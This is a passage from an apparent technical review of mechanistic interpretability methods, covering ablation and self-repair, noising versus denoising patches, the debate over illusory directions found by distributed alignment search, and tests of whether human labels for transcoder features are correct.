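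More recent models show a related pattern. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output. The cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. To test whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one, they rescaled the earlier layer's output. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output pointed in the same direction as the missing output and so partly replaced it, most strongly in early layers.

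Their analysis of individual directions is more relevant to features. Among the directions in which the earlier layer wrote most strongly, many had a response close to −1, meaning the next layer subtracted one unit for every unit written. Others had a response around +0.5, so the next layer reinforced them. If a feature lies along a direction with a response of −1, removing it would barely change the residual stream one layer later, to a linear approximation. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be why researchers need such large multiples to steer models with features, but they did not test it.

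They caution that removing a whole layer's contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the replacement they saw may come from a separate self-repair mechanism. They measured the direction of the response, not how much of the answer it preserved. They found no such reversal in GPT-2, so reversal probably doesn't explain the backup heads there.

It is unclear how much any of this affects circuit tracing, because the method blocks some compensation. With attention patterns frozen, a later head can't attend to a different position, although the information it copies can change. MLPs inside the patched range can't respond at all. A feature could therefore look more necessary in a circuit-tracing experiment than it would if the whole model could respond.

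### Mueller's case against simple counterfactual tests

Mueller argues that these problems affect nearly all causal work in interpretability, because it relies on the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Ablating components one at a time will miss causes that have substitutes, and nobody knows how many such causes there are. Mueller adds that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case ablation would consistently miss the same kinds of feature. This would matter even to someone willing to accept some omissions when searching a large model.

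The problem is less severe in neural networks because components can have graded effects. When two components both promote an answer, their effects usually add up, so removing either lowers the margin slightly, and a sensitive measurement will detect the change. Mueller concedes this, and also that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model by 2024, when he was writing. There was already much better evidence for backups that switch on after damage. He adds that researchers often start with graded effects but then keep only components above a threshold, which discards small contributions.

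His other argument is that the output can depend on B, and B on A, without the output depending on A. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The same can happen in a circuit. Suppose A activates B, which adds 2 logits to the margin, while A also takes away 2 by another route. Removing B lowers the margin by 2, but removing A leaves it unchanged because A's two effects, though real, cancel out.

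A researcher can safely chain the two steps if A can set B to any of its values and every path from A to the output runs through B. Mueller thinks this is unlikely for individual neurons or features, because many other paths exist. He recommends reading each edge in a circuit as a claim about only the two nodes it connects.

Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small open model that can continue a numbered list. An earlier circuit for this behaviour contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing leading into it, because the method had kept only components that affected the output. He changed the measured outcome from the next token to the activation of that feature. He then found that features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. These features help to build an intermediate step, and a test of whether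 they are necessary for the final answer could easily miss that role.

### Whether necessity is the right demand

Ameisen and colleagues interpret such cases differently. They call necessity "a somewhat restrictive notion" and say that a mechanism can be important to identify even if the output doesn't strictly depend on it, especially where several mechanisms work in parallel, as they often see in their graphs.

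This is a fair objection to using necessity as the test of whether something belongs in a circuit. In the backup example above, A produces the whole margin on every ordinary run, so an explanation that left it out would be wrong. But parallel mechanisms make single ablations uninformative only when one mechanism can substitute for another. When Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path promotes sports in general and another promotes basketball. Suppressing either path had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other path.

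The objection also makes it too easy to excuse a failed test. When removing a feature has no effect, researchers can say that something else must have compensated. That claim is testable, and until someone finds the substitute, the null result should count as evidence against the feature's role.

### What a positive or null result licenses

If removing a component breaks the behaviour, and controls rule out reconstruction error and general disruption as the cause, then the behaviour depends on that component for the tested prompts and replacement value. Joshi and colleagues describe the result of ablating a circuit similarly, as an effect of the chosen ablation and "not yet a unique localisation". Researchers have found disjoint groups of neurons that each flip the same answer, so a positive result doesn't establish that the behaviour is located in the removed component. It also doesn't show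 that the component is specific to the behaviour. For example, removing a feature for "this is a question" might break the Dallas answer along with thousands of others.

If the edit removed the component, a null result shows that the model can produce the behaviour without it when the unfrozen parts can respond. The component may play no part, have a substitute, or have effects that cancel. But the edit may have failed to remove it because the dictionary captured only a fraction of the representation. Checking the features immediately downstream can narrow down the explanation. If they haven't changed either, the component probably has little influence on this prompt or the edit was too weak. If they have changed but the output hasn't, something later made up for the loss or the output didn't depend on them.

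Removing components together can distinguish between some of these cases. The table shows four ways A and B could produce a margin of 3.

| How A and B produce the margin | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B switches on when A is gone | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Each adds 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both are required | 3 | 3 | 3 |

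A joint drop larger than the sum of the separate drops suggests redundancy. The researcher should make this comparison in logits, because two contributions that simply add in logits could produce the same pattern in probabilities. She also needs the random-feature control, with the same number of active features and a total change of the same size. If the joint effect holds up under these checks, she has shown that at least one of A and B is necessary.

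Finding the right pair of features to remove together is harder. A pruned graph with 50 features has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and a backup that is normally inactive won't be among them. To find backups, the researcher can remove one feature, see which others become more active or more influential, remove those as well, and repeat. This doesn't work for two features that are active all along, because removing one may not change the other. Inhibiting a supernode helps a little because it edits several features at once, but people build supernodes from features that look alike. Mueller describes a case this grouping could miss, in which one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both promote the names of countries. On a narrow set of prompts, the two may be interchangeable. He recommends using more varied prompts, which might activate one without the other,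 and injecting each component where it is normally inactive to see whether the behaviour appears.

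## Testing whether the component is sufficient

A component is sufficient for a behaviour if supplying its value produces the behaviour while the rest of the model runs as usual. Researchers also call a whole circuit sufficient when it reproduces the behaviour with everything else ablated, but that is a question about completeness. Testing a single component takes two prompts. On the clean prompt x the model gives the answer of interest, and on the corrupted prompt x̃, which differs in some chosen respect, it does not. Let c(x) be the value of component c on the clean prompt and m the logit margin in favour of the clean answer. Then c is sufficient on a set of such pairs if, for every pair,

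m(x̃) ≤ 0 without the edit, and m(x̃) > 0 under do(c = c(x)).

The corrupted prompt supplies everything except c, so the result depends on what that prompt contains. Suppose a researcher patches the Texas features into "the capital of the state containing Oakland is". The model also needs a prompt that asks for a capital to answer "Austin", and this one does. In "the state containing Oakland is", the same features would more likely produce "Texas", which is what Haiku answered when the researchers inhibited its "capital" group. The Texas features may therefore be sufficient for "Austin" only when the prompt already asks for a capital. The same may be true of the California features in the swap.

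### Clean runs, corrupted runs and logic gates

Patching a clean value into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether a component is sufficient. Patching a corrupted value into the clean run ("noising") is a form of resample ablation, so it tests whether the component is necessary. The two tests can give opposite results for the same component, depending on how it combines with other components.

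*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which several components can feed into another. In an AND gate, the receiving component has its effect only if all its inputs are intact. In an OR gate, one intact input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes part of the effect. The table shows the margin that inputs A and B would produce in each case, where 1 means the input has its clean value and 0 means it has its corrupted value.

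| A | B | AND | OR | ADDER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Noising starts from the bottom row and switches one input off, while denoising starts from the top row and switches one input on. Patching one input at a time therefore has the following effects.

| Gate | Fall in margin from noising A | Rise in margin from denoising A |
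| --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 3 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 3 |
| ADDER | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Noising misses both inputs of an OR gate, and denoising misses both inputs of an AND gate. So a component may matter even if denoising it has no effect, because its partner may have been missing from the corrupted run.

Denoising can also separate two cases that look the same under ablation. If A and B are both active and either is enough, restoring either one in the corrupted run produces the full margin of 3. If B is a backup that switches on only when A is gone, B is off in the clean run, so patching in its clean value of zero does nothing, while restoring A still produces 3. This assumes that B is also off in the corrupted run, which the researcher can check by measuring its activation there.

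Chen and colleagues sort the connections in a circuit by running a circuit-discovery method once with noising and once with denoising. They classify connections found only with noising as AND, those found only with denoising as OR, and those found with both as ADDER. Most existing methods use noising alone, so their circuits tend to leave out OR gates. A method that removes connections one at a time will usually still find one of two OR inputs, because once it has removed one, the other has no substitute. Which one it keeps may depend on the order of removal.

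They checked the sorting in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, which uses sentences like the one about Mary and John. For each component, they removed one or two incoming connections, repeated this 30 times, and measured how much the output distribution shifted. For AND gates, removing one connection shifted the output about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two shifted the output much more than removing one.

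Chen and colleagues take this as support for the three gates, but part of the result follows from how they sorted the connections. They label a connection OR only if noising missed it, so removing it alone should do little. Comparing one removal with two gives better evidence because the sorting didn't use that comparison. The labels also depend on the size of the two circuits. If noising keeps many more connections than denoising, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND, so the team kept the circuits about the same size. They report that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths with different functions that the task needs. The practical lesson for someone testing a feature is to patch in both directions and report both effects.

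### A patch that works through a silent route

Denoising succeeds when patching a component's clean value into the corrupted run produces the clean answer. This can happen even if the model doesn't normally use that component to reach the answer, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows with a tiny network.

The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputs y = 2·h2 + h3. The output is always x, and it comes from h3. The value h1 also equals x, but the output doesn't depend on it, so h1 is disconnected. The value h2 would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero for every input, so h2 is dormant.

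Now patch the network along a direction instead of replacing a whole hidden value. If h is the hidden state on x, h′ the hidden state on another input x′, and v a vector of length 1, the patched state is

h + ((h′ − h)·v) v.

This copies from the other run only the part of the state that lies along v. Take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected value with the dormant one and leaves out h3. The difference between the two states is (x′ − x, 0, x′ − x), and its component along v is (x′ − x)/√2. Multiplying by v again gives the change

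((x′ − x)/2, (x′ − x)/2, 0).

The output becomes 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′, the same as if the researcher had replaced the whole input. For x = 1 and x′ = 5, these are the possible patches:

| Patch | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 alone | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 alone | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

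In the last row, the patch produces the right output through a route that the network never uses. The component that normally carries the answer, h3, still has its old value of 1. The patch reads the difference between the inputs from h1, which does not affect the output, and writes it into h2, which no input ever activates. Patching either h1 or h2 alone has no effect.

Makelov and colleagues point out that this description depends on treating h1, h2 and h3 as the natural units. Rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer can put the suspicious direction in the place of h3 without changing the function the network computes. They argue that an equivalent rotation in a real model would have to mix the insides of an MLP with the residual stream. They think this would make the explanation worse, because different kinds of component seem to do different jobs.

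### The name-position experiment

The main test on a real model uses GPT-2 Small and the task with Mary and John. Earlier work had found that certain attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and the earlier work found no significant contribution from it.

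Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it has a desired effect on the output. They trained two directions to make the model answer as if the two names had swapped positions, one in the activations of the layer-8 MLP and the other in the residual stream after layer 8. They then tested both on new names, places and sentence templates.

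An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations don't affect what it writes. These dimensions form the null space of the MLP's output weights. The team could therefore split the trained direction into a disconnected part, which lies in the null space, and a remainder that affects the MLP's output. They made a similar split for the residual stream, using the weights of three heads that copy the name.

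| What they patched | Average fall in logit margin | Answers that flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

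A fall of 100% means the margin between the names disappears, and the −8% means it grew slightly. Copying the whole MLP activation doesn't move the answer towards the other name, yet copying one direction of it removes almost half the margin. Removing the disconnected part of that direction, which can't influence the output by itself, eliminates most of this effect. In the residual stream, copying the trained direction has a similar effect to copying the whole state, and removing the disconnected part makes little difference.

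The team also looked at the MLP's output, which barely distinguished the two name orders in ordinary runs but distinguished them strongly after the patch. They even found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. This is perhaps the most worrying result for anyone using DAS, because a random MLP has learned nothing about names.

They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. The residual stream brings the feature to the MLP, so some directions in the neuron activations will correlate with it, including some in the null space of the output weights. The output weights can write almost any vector to the residual stream, so some pattern of neuron activations will produce the feature's effect. A direction that combines the two passes the patching test even if the MLP plays no part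 in the behaviour.

Makelov and colleagues report the same pattern for factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. Intervening along a direction trained for a pair of facts could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect vanished without the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. This may explain why others had managed to edit a fact in layers where the model did not seem to store it. They found that, in a range of middle layers, a common editing method does nearly the same thing as intervening along one direction, and that this intervention also depends on the disconnected part.

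### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, dispute both the test and the name "illusion". They first apply the null-space test to h3 in the toy network, the direction everyone agrees is right. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so removing everything they ignore from h3's vector, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). h3 fails the test because patching with this vector from x′ = 5 into x = 1 raises the output to only 1.8, a rise that is 20% of the full effect.

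But the 20% comes from using a vector of length less than 1. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and the rescaled vector (0, 2, 1)/√5 transfers the whole effect. The difference along it is 4/√5, which the weights multiply by √5 to give 4. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling, which the original code does, would make the problem worse, but in this example it removes the problem.

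Wu and colleagues are right that the null-space test can't identify the true route in the toy network, though not quite for the reason they give. The network's output is one number, so it depends on only one direction of the hidden state, and every direction that affects the output leaves the same remainder once its null-space part is removed and the rest is rescaled. The suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 therefore passes too. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, compared with 20% for h3, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order.

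They argue more generally that when the input changes, the activations usually change in some directions that later layers read and some that those layers ignore. A direction that describes this change accurately will therefore often have a part in the null space, so having such a part does not by itself indicate a problem.

They also consider the evidence from real models weak. Patching along the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own work on another model, they report flipping about 85%. They add that a fall in the logit margin can sound more impressive than it is. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same.

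That example is arithmetically correct but not typical of the experiment. The average margin on this task is about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing that margin by 46.7% leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. The answer stays the same, but this is a sizeable change for one direction in one layer. Several components usually contribute to such a signal, and Makelov and colleagues argue that three with this effect would flip the answer.

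The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. The team used DAS to train a direction on a single pair of facts and then tested it on the same pair. A direction that only makes the model return the other prompt's answer would pass this test, so the result is weak evidence about how the model stores facts. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say their results suggest the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of that version.

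The two sides disagree less about GPT-2 Small than their language suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, the best direction flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position, and Makelov and colleagues agree. The two sides still disagree about whether an effect like the 46.7% would mislead anyone. It would mislead a researcher who measured only the logit margin and had no circuit from earlier work to compare with. The toy network shows that a patch can produce exactly the right output by a route the network doesn't use. It is less clear from these experiments how often this happens in practice.

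### When a part moves the output more than the whole

The most useful comparison in the name experiment may be with copying the whole MLP activation, because that involves no choice of direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general check, based on the observation that a trained direction often moves the output more than the whole state that contains it.

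Their explanation begins with a decomposition. Let Δ be the difference between the model's internal states at one place on two inputs, and let w be the gradient of the output there, which gives the sensitivity of the output to each direction. To first order, copying the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. Copying only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

e(d) = (d·Δ)(w·d).

If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w·Δ. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than this total only if the combined effect of the other directions is negative.

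Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. Let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so that copying the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching along (1, 0), the direction in which the state changes, also gives 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w gives 1.21, and patching perpendicular to that halfway direction gives −0.21. The halfway direction gives a larger effect than copying the whole state because patching along it also changes the second coordinate, which affects the output but doesn't change with the input. If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still gives 0.5 because that direction again combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

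A training objective that rewards larger effects will favour such halfway directions. If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole state, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ).

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the model's final state before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

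They tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They measured each result relative to the total effect, which is the change in log-odds between the two answers when the entire input is replaced. Copying the entire final state produces exactly this change. DAS with its usual cross-entropy objective, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer, exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. When they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the total effect, the median difference from it was 3.0%.

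DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places mapped inside six models of up to a billion parameters. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B has to finish a film review. Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 of the total effect, while the direction trained by DAS moved it by 0.86. With the attention patterns frozen, the trained direction also moved it by about 0.09, so nearly all of the excess had come from making later positions attend more to the verb. The excess was typically smaller than in this example, with a median of 0.14 of the total effect across the places where DAS had the larger effect.

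The size of a trained direction's effect also depends heavily on the training objective. When training targeted the local effect, meaning the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, the trained direction's effect came close to it. When training targeted the total effect, the trained direction usually exceeded the local effect. The theory behind this is only first-order, and inside the network at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 places, mostly through attention. The comparison of measured effects doesn't depend on the theory.

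Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone reporting such an effect.

1. Copy the whole state at the same place and measure the effect. Then copy it together with one other region of the same layer, and measure how much it adds to the effect of copying that other region alone. Use the larger of these two effects as the reference.
2. Report the direction's effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
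3. If copying the whole state has no detectable positive effect but the direction does, don't treat the direction's effect as evidence that the model uses this place.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention frozen to see how much of the effect runs through attention. Comparing the direction's effect with the whole activation's would have revealed a problem with the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small, since patching the whole activation gave −8% and patching the direction gave 46.7%. But the comparison reveals no problem in the toy network, where patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as copying the whole hidden state, so the ratio is 1. The comparison detects only effects that are too large, so it misses an effect that is the right size but comes through the wrong pathway.

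### What carries over to injected features

All this evidence concerns directions that researchers trained to change the output, whereas transcoder features are not trained to change the answer. The closest comparison in Tanyel and Ayvaz's work is the average difference between the states of two classes of input, which is also calculated without using the output. Its summed effect was 0.88 times that of copying the whole state. So it would be wrong to assume that injecting a feature exaggerates its effect two- or threefold.

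The MLP problem in GPT-2 Small doesn't directly apply to transcoder edits either. It depended on neuron activations that the MLP's output weights don't pass on, but a transcoder edit changes the MLP's output after those weights have been applied. Circuit tracing also usually freezes attention patterns, and more than half of the excess inside the network came through changes in those patterns.

In another respect, injecting a feature is riskier than patching along a direction. The patch in the toy network needed h1 to pick up the difference between the inputs, because h2 was zero in both runs. A researcher who injects a value can skip this step and set h2 to 2 directly, and y becomes 5. Activating a feature that is inactive on the prompt works the same way. It changes the output whenever later layers respond to that feature, even if the model would never have activated it in this role. The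 transcoder's training offers some protection, because the MLPs do write something like the feature's direction on texts where the feature is active. But this protection doesn't extend to prompts where the feature is inactive, or to values several times larger than normal.

Researchers also favour large effects, as the training objective does in DAS, when they pick influential features and then the intervention strength and layer range that work best. This is true even if the transcoder's training did not favour large effects.

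With a small change, the whole-state check also works for features. Suppose a researcher injects the California features into the Dallas prompt. For reference, she runs the Oakland prompt, copies all the MLP outputs at the same positions and layers into the Dallas prompt, and measures the log-odds of "Sacramento" over "Austin". The two prompts should differ only in the city and have matching positions. Suppose, for illustration, that injecting the features raises the log-odds by 7. If copying everything raises them by 2, most of the injection's effect comes from the choice and strength of the features. If copying everything raises them by 6, the injection is roughly in line with what those MLPs contribute on the Oakland prompt. A low reference doesn't prove that the features are irrelevant, since other information at the same place may counteract them. The researcher should look for that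 counteracting information before claiming that the model uses this route.

She should also inject the features at the strength they have on the Oakland prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues list using naturally occurring replacement values and measuring off-target effects among the controls for feature edits. If "Sacramento" appears only at a much higher strength, the features are sufficient at that strength, but this is weaker evidence about what the model normally does.

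Neither control would reveal the problem with the patch in the toy network, because the patched values come from a real run and the effect has the right size. Checking the intermediate values would reveal it, because the patch sets h2 to 2, although h2 is 0 on every input without the patch, and leaves h3 unchanged. The equivalent check for the injection is to compare the later features with those in the Oakland run. If the proposed route is right, features for saying "Sacramento" should become active at roughly their usual level, and features that are inactive on both prompts should stay inactive.

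The researcher can then repeat the injection while holding the proposed intermediate features at their values from the unedited Dallas run. If the model still outputs "Sacramento" when the features for saying it are held fixed, the injection is working at least partly by another route. In the toy network, holding h3 at 1 doesn't change the effect of the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2, so the effect can't have gone through h3. Holding h2 at 0 returns the output to 1.

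## Testing whether the human label is correct

Renaming a feature changes none of the measurements described so far. If a researcher suppresses a feature and the model stops answering "Austin", the result is the same whether she calls the feature "Texas", "southern states" or "places near Austin". But the claim that the model reaches its answer by way of Texas depends on the name, so the name needs a separate test.

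A label is a hypothesis about when a feature is active and what it then does. An experiment can separate two labels only if they predict different results. On the Dallas prompt, suppressing the feature should make "Austin" less likely whether the feature stands for Texas, southern states or Dallas, or merely promotes the word "Austin". Better controls for reconstruction error don't help tell these labels apart, because all four still predict a fall. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general problem with sentiment and topic. Testing whether a model represents the two separately requires texts in which one changes and the other stays the same.

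The swap to California is more informative because the model then answered Sacramento. If the "Texas" and "California" groups had both stood for "whichever state the question is about", replacing one with the other should have made no difference. But the swap doesn't rule out narrower labels, since features for northern California or the Californian government could also have led to Sacramento.

### When a feature fires and what it does

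A label can describe either the inputs that activate a feature or the effect the feature has on later layers and the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two differ. One feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the inputs and the effect suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have suggested alone.

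Inhibiting or activating a feature tests only its effects, because the researcher sets the activation herself and overrides whatever would normally determine it. Editing an earlier feature gives some evidence about what activates a later one. For example, inhibiting the "Dallas" feature reduced the "Texas" feature to zero, but this covers only one prompt, and the method guarantees part of that drop. To find out what activates a feature in general, the researcher has to run the unedited model on new text.

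Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a separate test for each half. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average, which is a lenient standard. In the output test, they amplify the feature while the model under study continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", and do the same with two random features. A second language model must then pick which of the three sets of texts fits the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

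They applied both tests to thousands of features and neurons in four models. Labels based on the texts that most activate a feature, the usual method, did better on the input test. Labels based on the tokens a feature promotes did better on the output test. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. Output labels were hard to get right for features of MLP layers. The second model chose correctly only about 45–50% of the time for these features, compared with about 66% for features of the residual stream. This is a concern for circuit tracing because transcoder features also act through MLP outputs, although the study did not include transcoders.

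They compared the input and output labels of 100 features by hand, using only labels that had passed the tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For another 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature was active on references to political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. For the remaining 13, the labels had no clear relation. One of these features was active on mentions of notable places and organisations but promoted words about self-reflection and purpose.

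In an attribution graph, a feature's incoming edges concern what activates it and its outgoing edges concern what it does, but one short label covers both. If the researcher derived the label from the texts that activate the feature, she has little basis for using it to interpret the outgoing edges. A successful inhibition can't show that the label describes the incoming edges.

### Labels that fit one prompt

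Arithmetic is one of the few areas where researchers can check the input half of a label completely. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. The plots revealed "numerous mistakes" in labels they had based on ordinary text examples. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, but they had labeled it "the sum ends in 5" because of what came after it in the examples.

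Whether the feature means "the sum ends in 5" or "6 plus 9", it should be active on the prompt 36 + 59, and suppressing it should disturb the last digit of 95. To tell the two labels apart, the researcher needs a sum such as 32 + 43, which also ends in 5 but contains no 6 or 9. On that prompt, the feature should be active if it means "the sum ends in 5" and inactive if it means "6 plus 9", in which case multiplying its activation by −1 will do nothing.

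Sometimes the structure of the model rules out a label without any experiment. Suppose that a feature reads the two numbers x and y directly. Its input before the threshold is then u(x) + v(y) plus a constant, where u and v are the contributions of the two numbers. It follows that

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is more than twice the threshold, so at least one input on the right must exceed the threshold too. The feature is therefore also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 and can't mean "the sum is 5". The model needs an intermediate step, and Ameisen and colleagues think that features such as "6 plus 9" provide it.

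The labels "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" are consistent with the earlier interventions on this sum, which gave 98 and 91, because they predict only that the last digit will be wrong. The explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself fits only the first result. If the nine wrong digits were equally likely, a prediction of the new digit made in advance would be right by chance about one time in nine. A researcher who looks for an explanation after seeing the digit is much more likely to find one that fits by chance.

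A label can also describe a feature's effect correctly but imply that the feature is active on more inputs than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. A researcher who tested only one of these prompts could suppress the features that promote "during" and see the word become less likely, without learning that her label fails on other prompts.

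A feature can also miss part of the category its label names. A specialised feature may take over some cases from a general one, leaving something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Tests with Dallas and Chicago would not reveal the exception. Other features respond to unrelated things. The group that Ameisen and colleagues used for Michael Jordan includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. They include such features if the relevant part matters on the prompt. This is reasonable for explaining one answer, but the label then describes the feature's role on that prompt, and it would be a mistake to apply it to other prompts.

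### Neurons for "Paris" that carry nothing about Paris

An intervention can pass nearly all the usual checks and still mislead about what a circuit represents. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a single-author preprint on small models, describes such a case. The first of its two studies tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capitals. Each question offered two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm", and the study measured the logit margin between the right letter and the wrong one.

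For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons from two layers. Six had the largest measured effects when set to zero, and the other six had the next-largest estimated effects. Yavuz made all edits at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz measured every one.

Setting all 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Summing the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), and no pair's interaction exceeded the study's threshold. When the questions were reworded, the subsets kept nearly the same ranking, with correlations between 0.96 and 1.00. On ten new questions, zeroing a group of neurons chosen beforehand lowered the margin by 24%.

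Then Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with the ones they take on other capital questions.

| Neurons edited | New values | Change in margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 selected | Zero | −27% |
| 12 selected | From a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| 12 selected | From a question with the other correct letter | +1% |
| 12 selected | Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| 12 random | Zero | 0% |

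The neurons' activations barely vary from question to question. Typically they are 2.53, and they deviate from the average on other questions by 0.12, which is about 5% as large. If the effect on the margin is proportional to the change in activation, swapping in another question's values should move the margin by about 5% of 27%, or just over 1%, which is consistent with the measurements.

The 12 neurons support the right answer to the Paris question, but they don't seem to carry "Paris". If they did, writing in their values from a question about another country should have removed it and lowered the margin, which didn't happen. The neurons also matter on new questions where the answer is a different capital, and neurons for Paris shouldn't. They don't seem to carry the correct letter either, since values from questions with the other letter made no difference. A researcher who had tested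 only the Paris question might well have labeled them "Paris", because the effect survived rewording and a random control did nothing.

The neurons' actual contribution is still unknown. Yavuz concludes only that zeroing them removes a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on. The signal might reflect something all the prompts share, such as the multiple-choice format, but Yavuz did not test this.

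The study also doesn't show that the model lacks neurons for Paris. Yavuz edited only the last token, where the model has to produce a letter, and information about the city may be at earlier tokens. Selecting neurons by the effect of setting them to zero also favours those with large activations, whether or not those activations vary. The results on the ten questions are therefore weak evidence of how often labels fail. They show, however, that a random-neuron control, additive effects and transfer don't protect against this kind of error. The replacement test came out differently in the preprint's second study, on two-step questions, where values from other questions did disrupt the answers.

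Transcoder features are zero on most text, so they are less likely to be constant everywhere, but some may always be on within a family of similar prompts. Ameisen and colleagues mention "this is a math problem" features, which they leave out of their diagrams as necessary but boring. Suppressing one might ruin the answer to 36 + 59 and to every other sum. A researcher who tested only 36 + 59 could mistake the feature for one about those particular numbers.

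### Scoring labels on many examples

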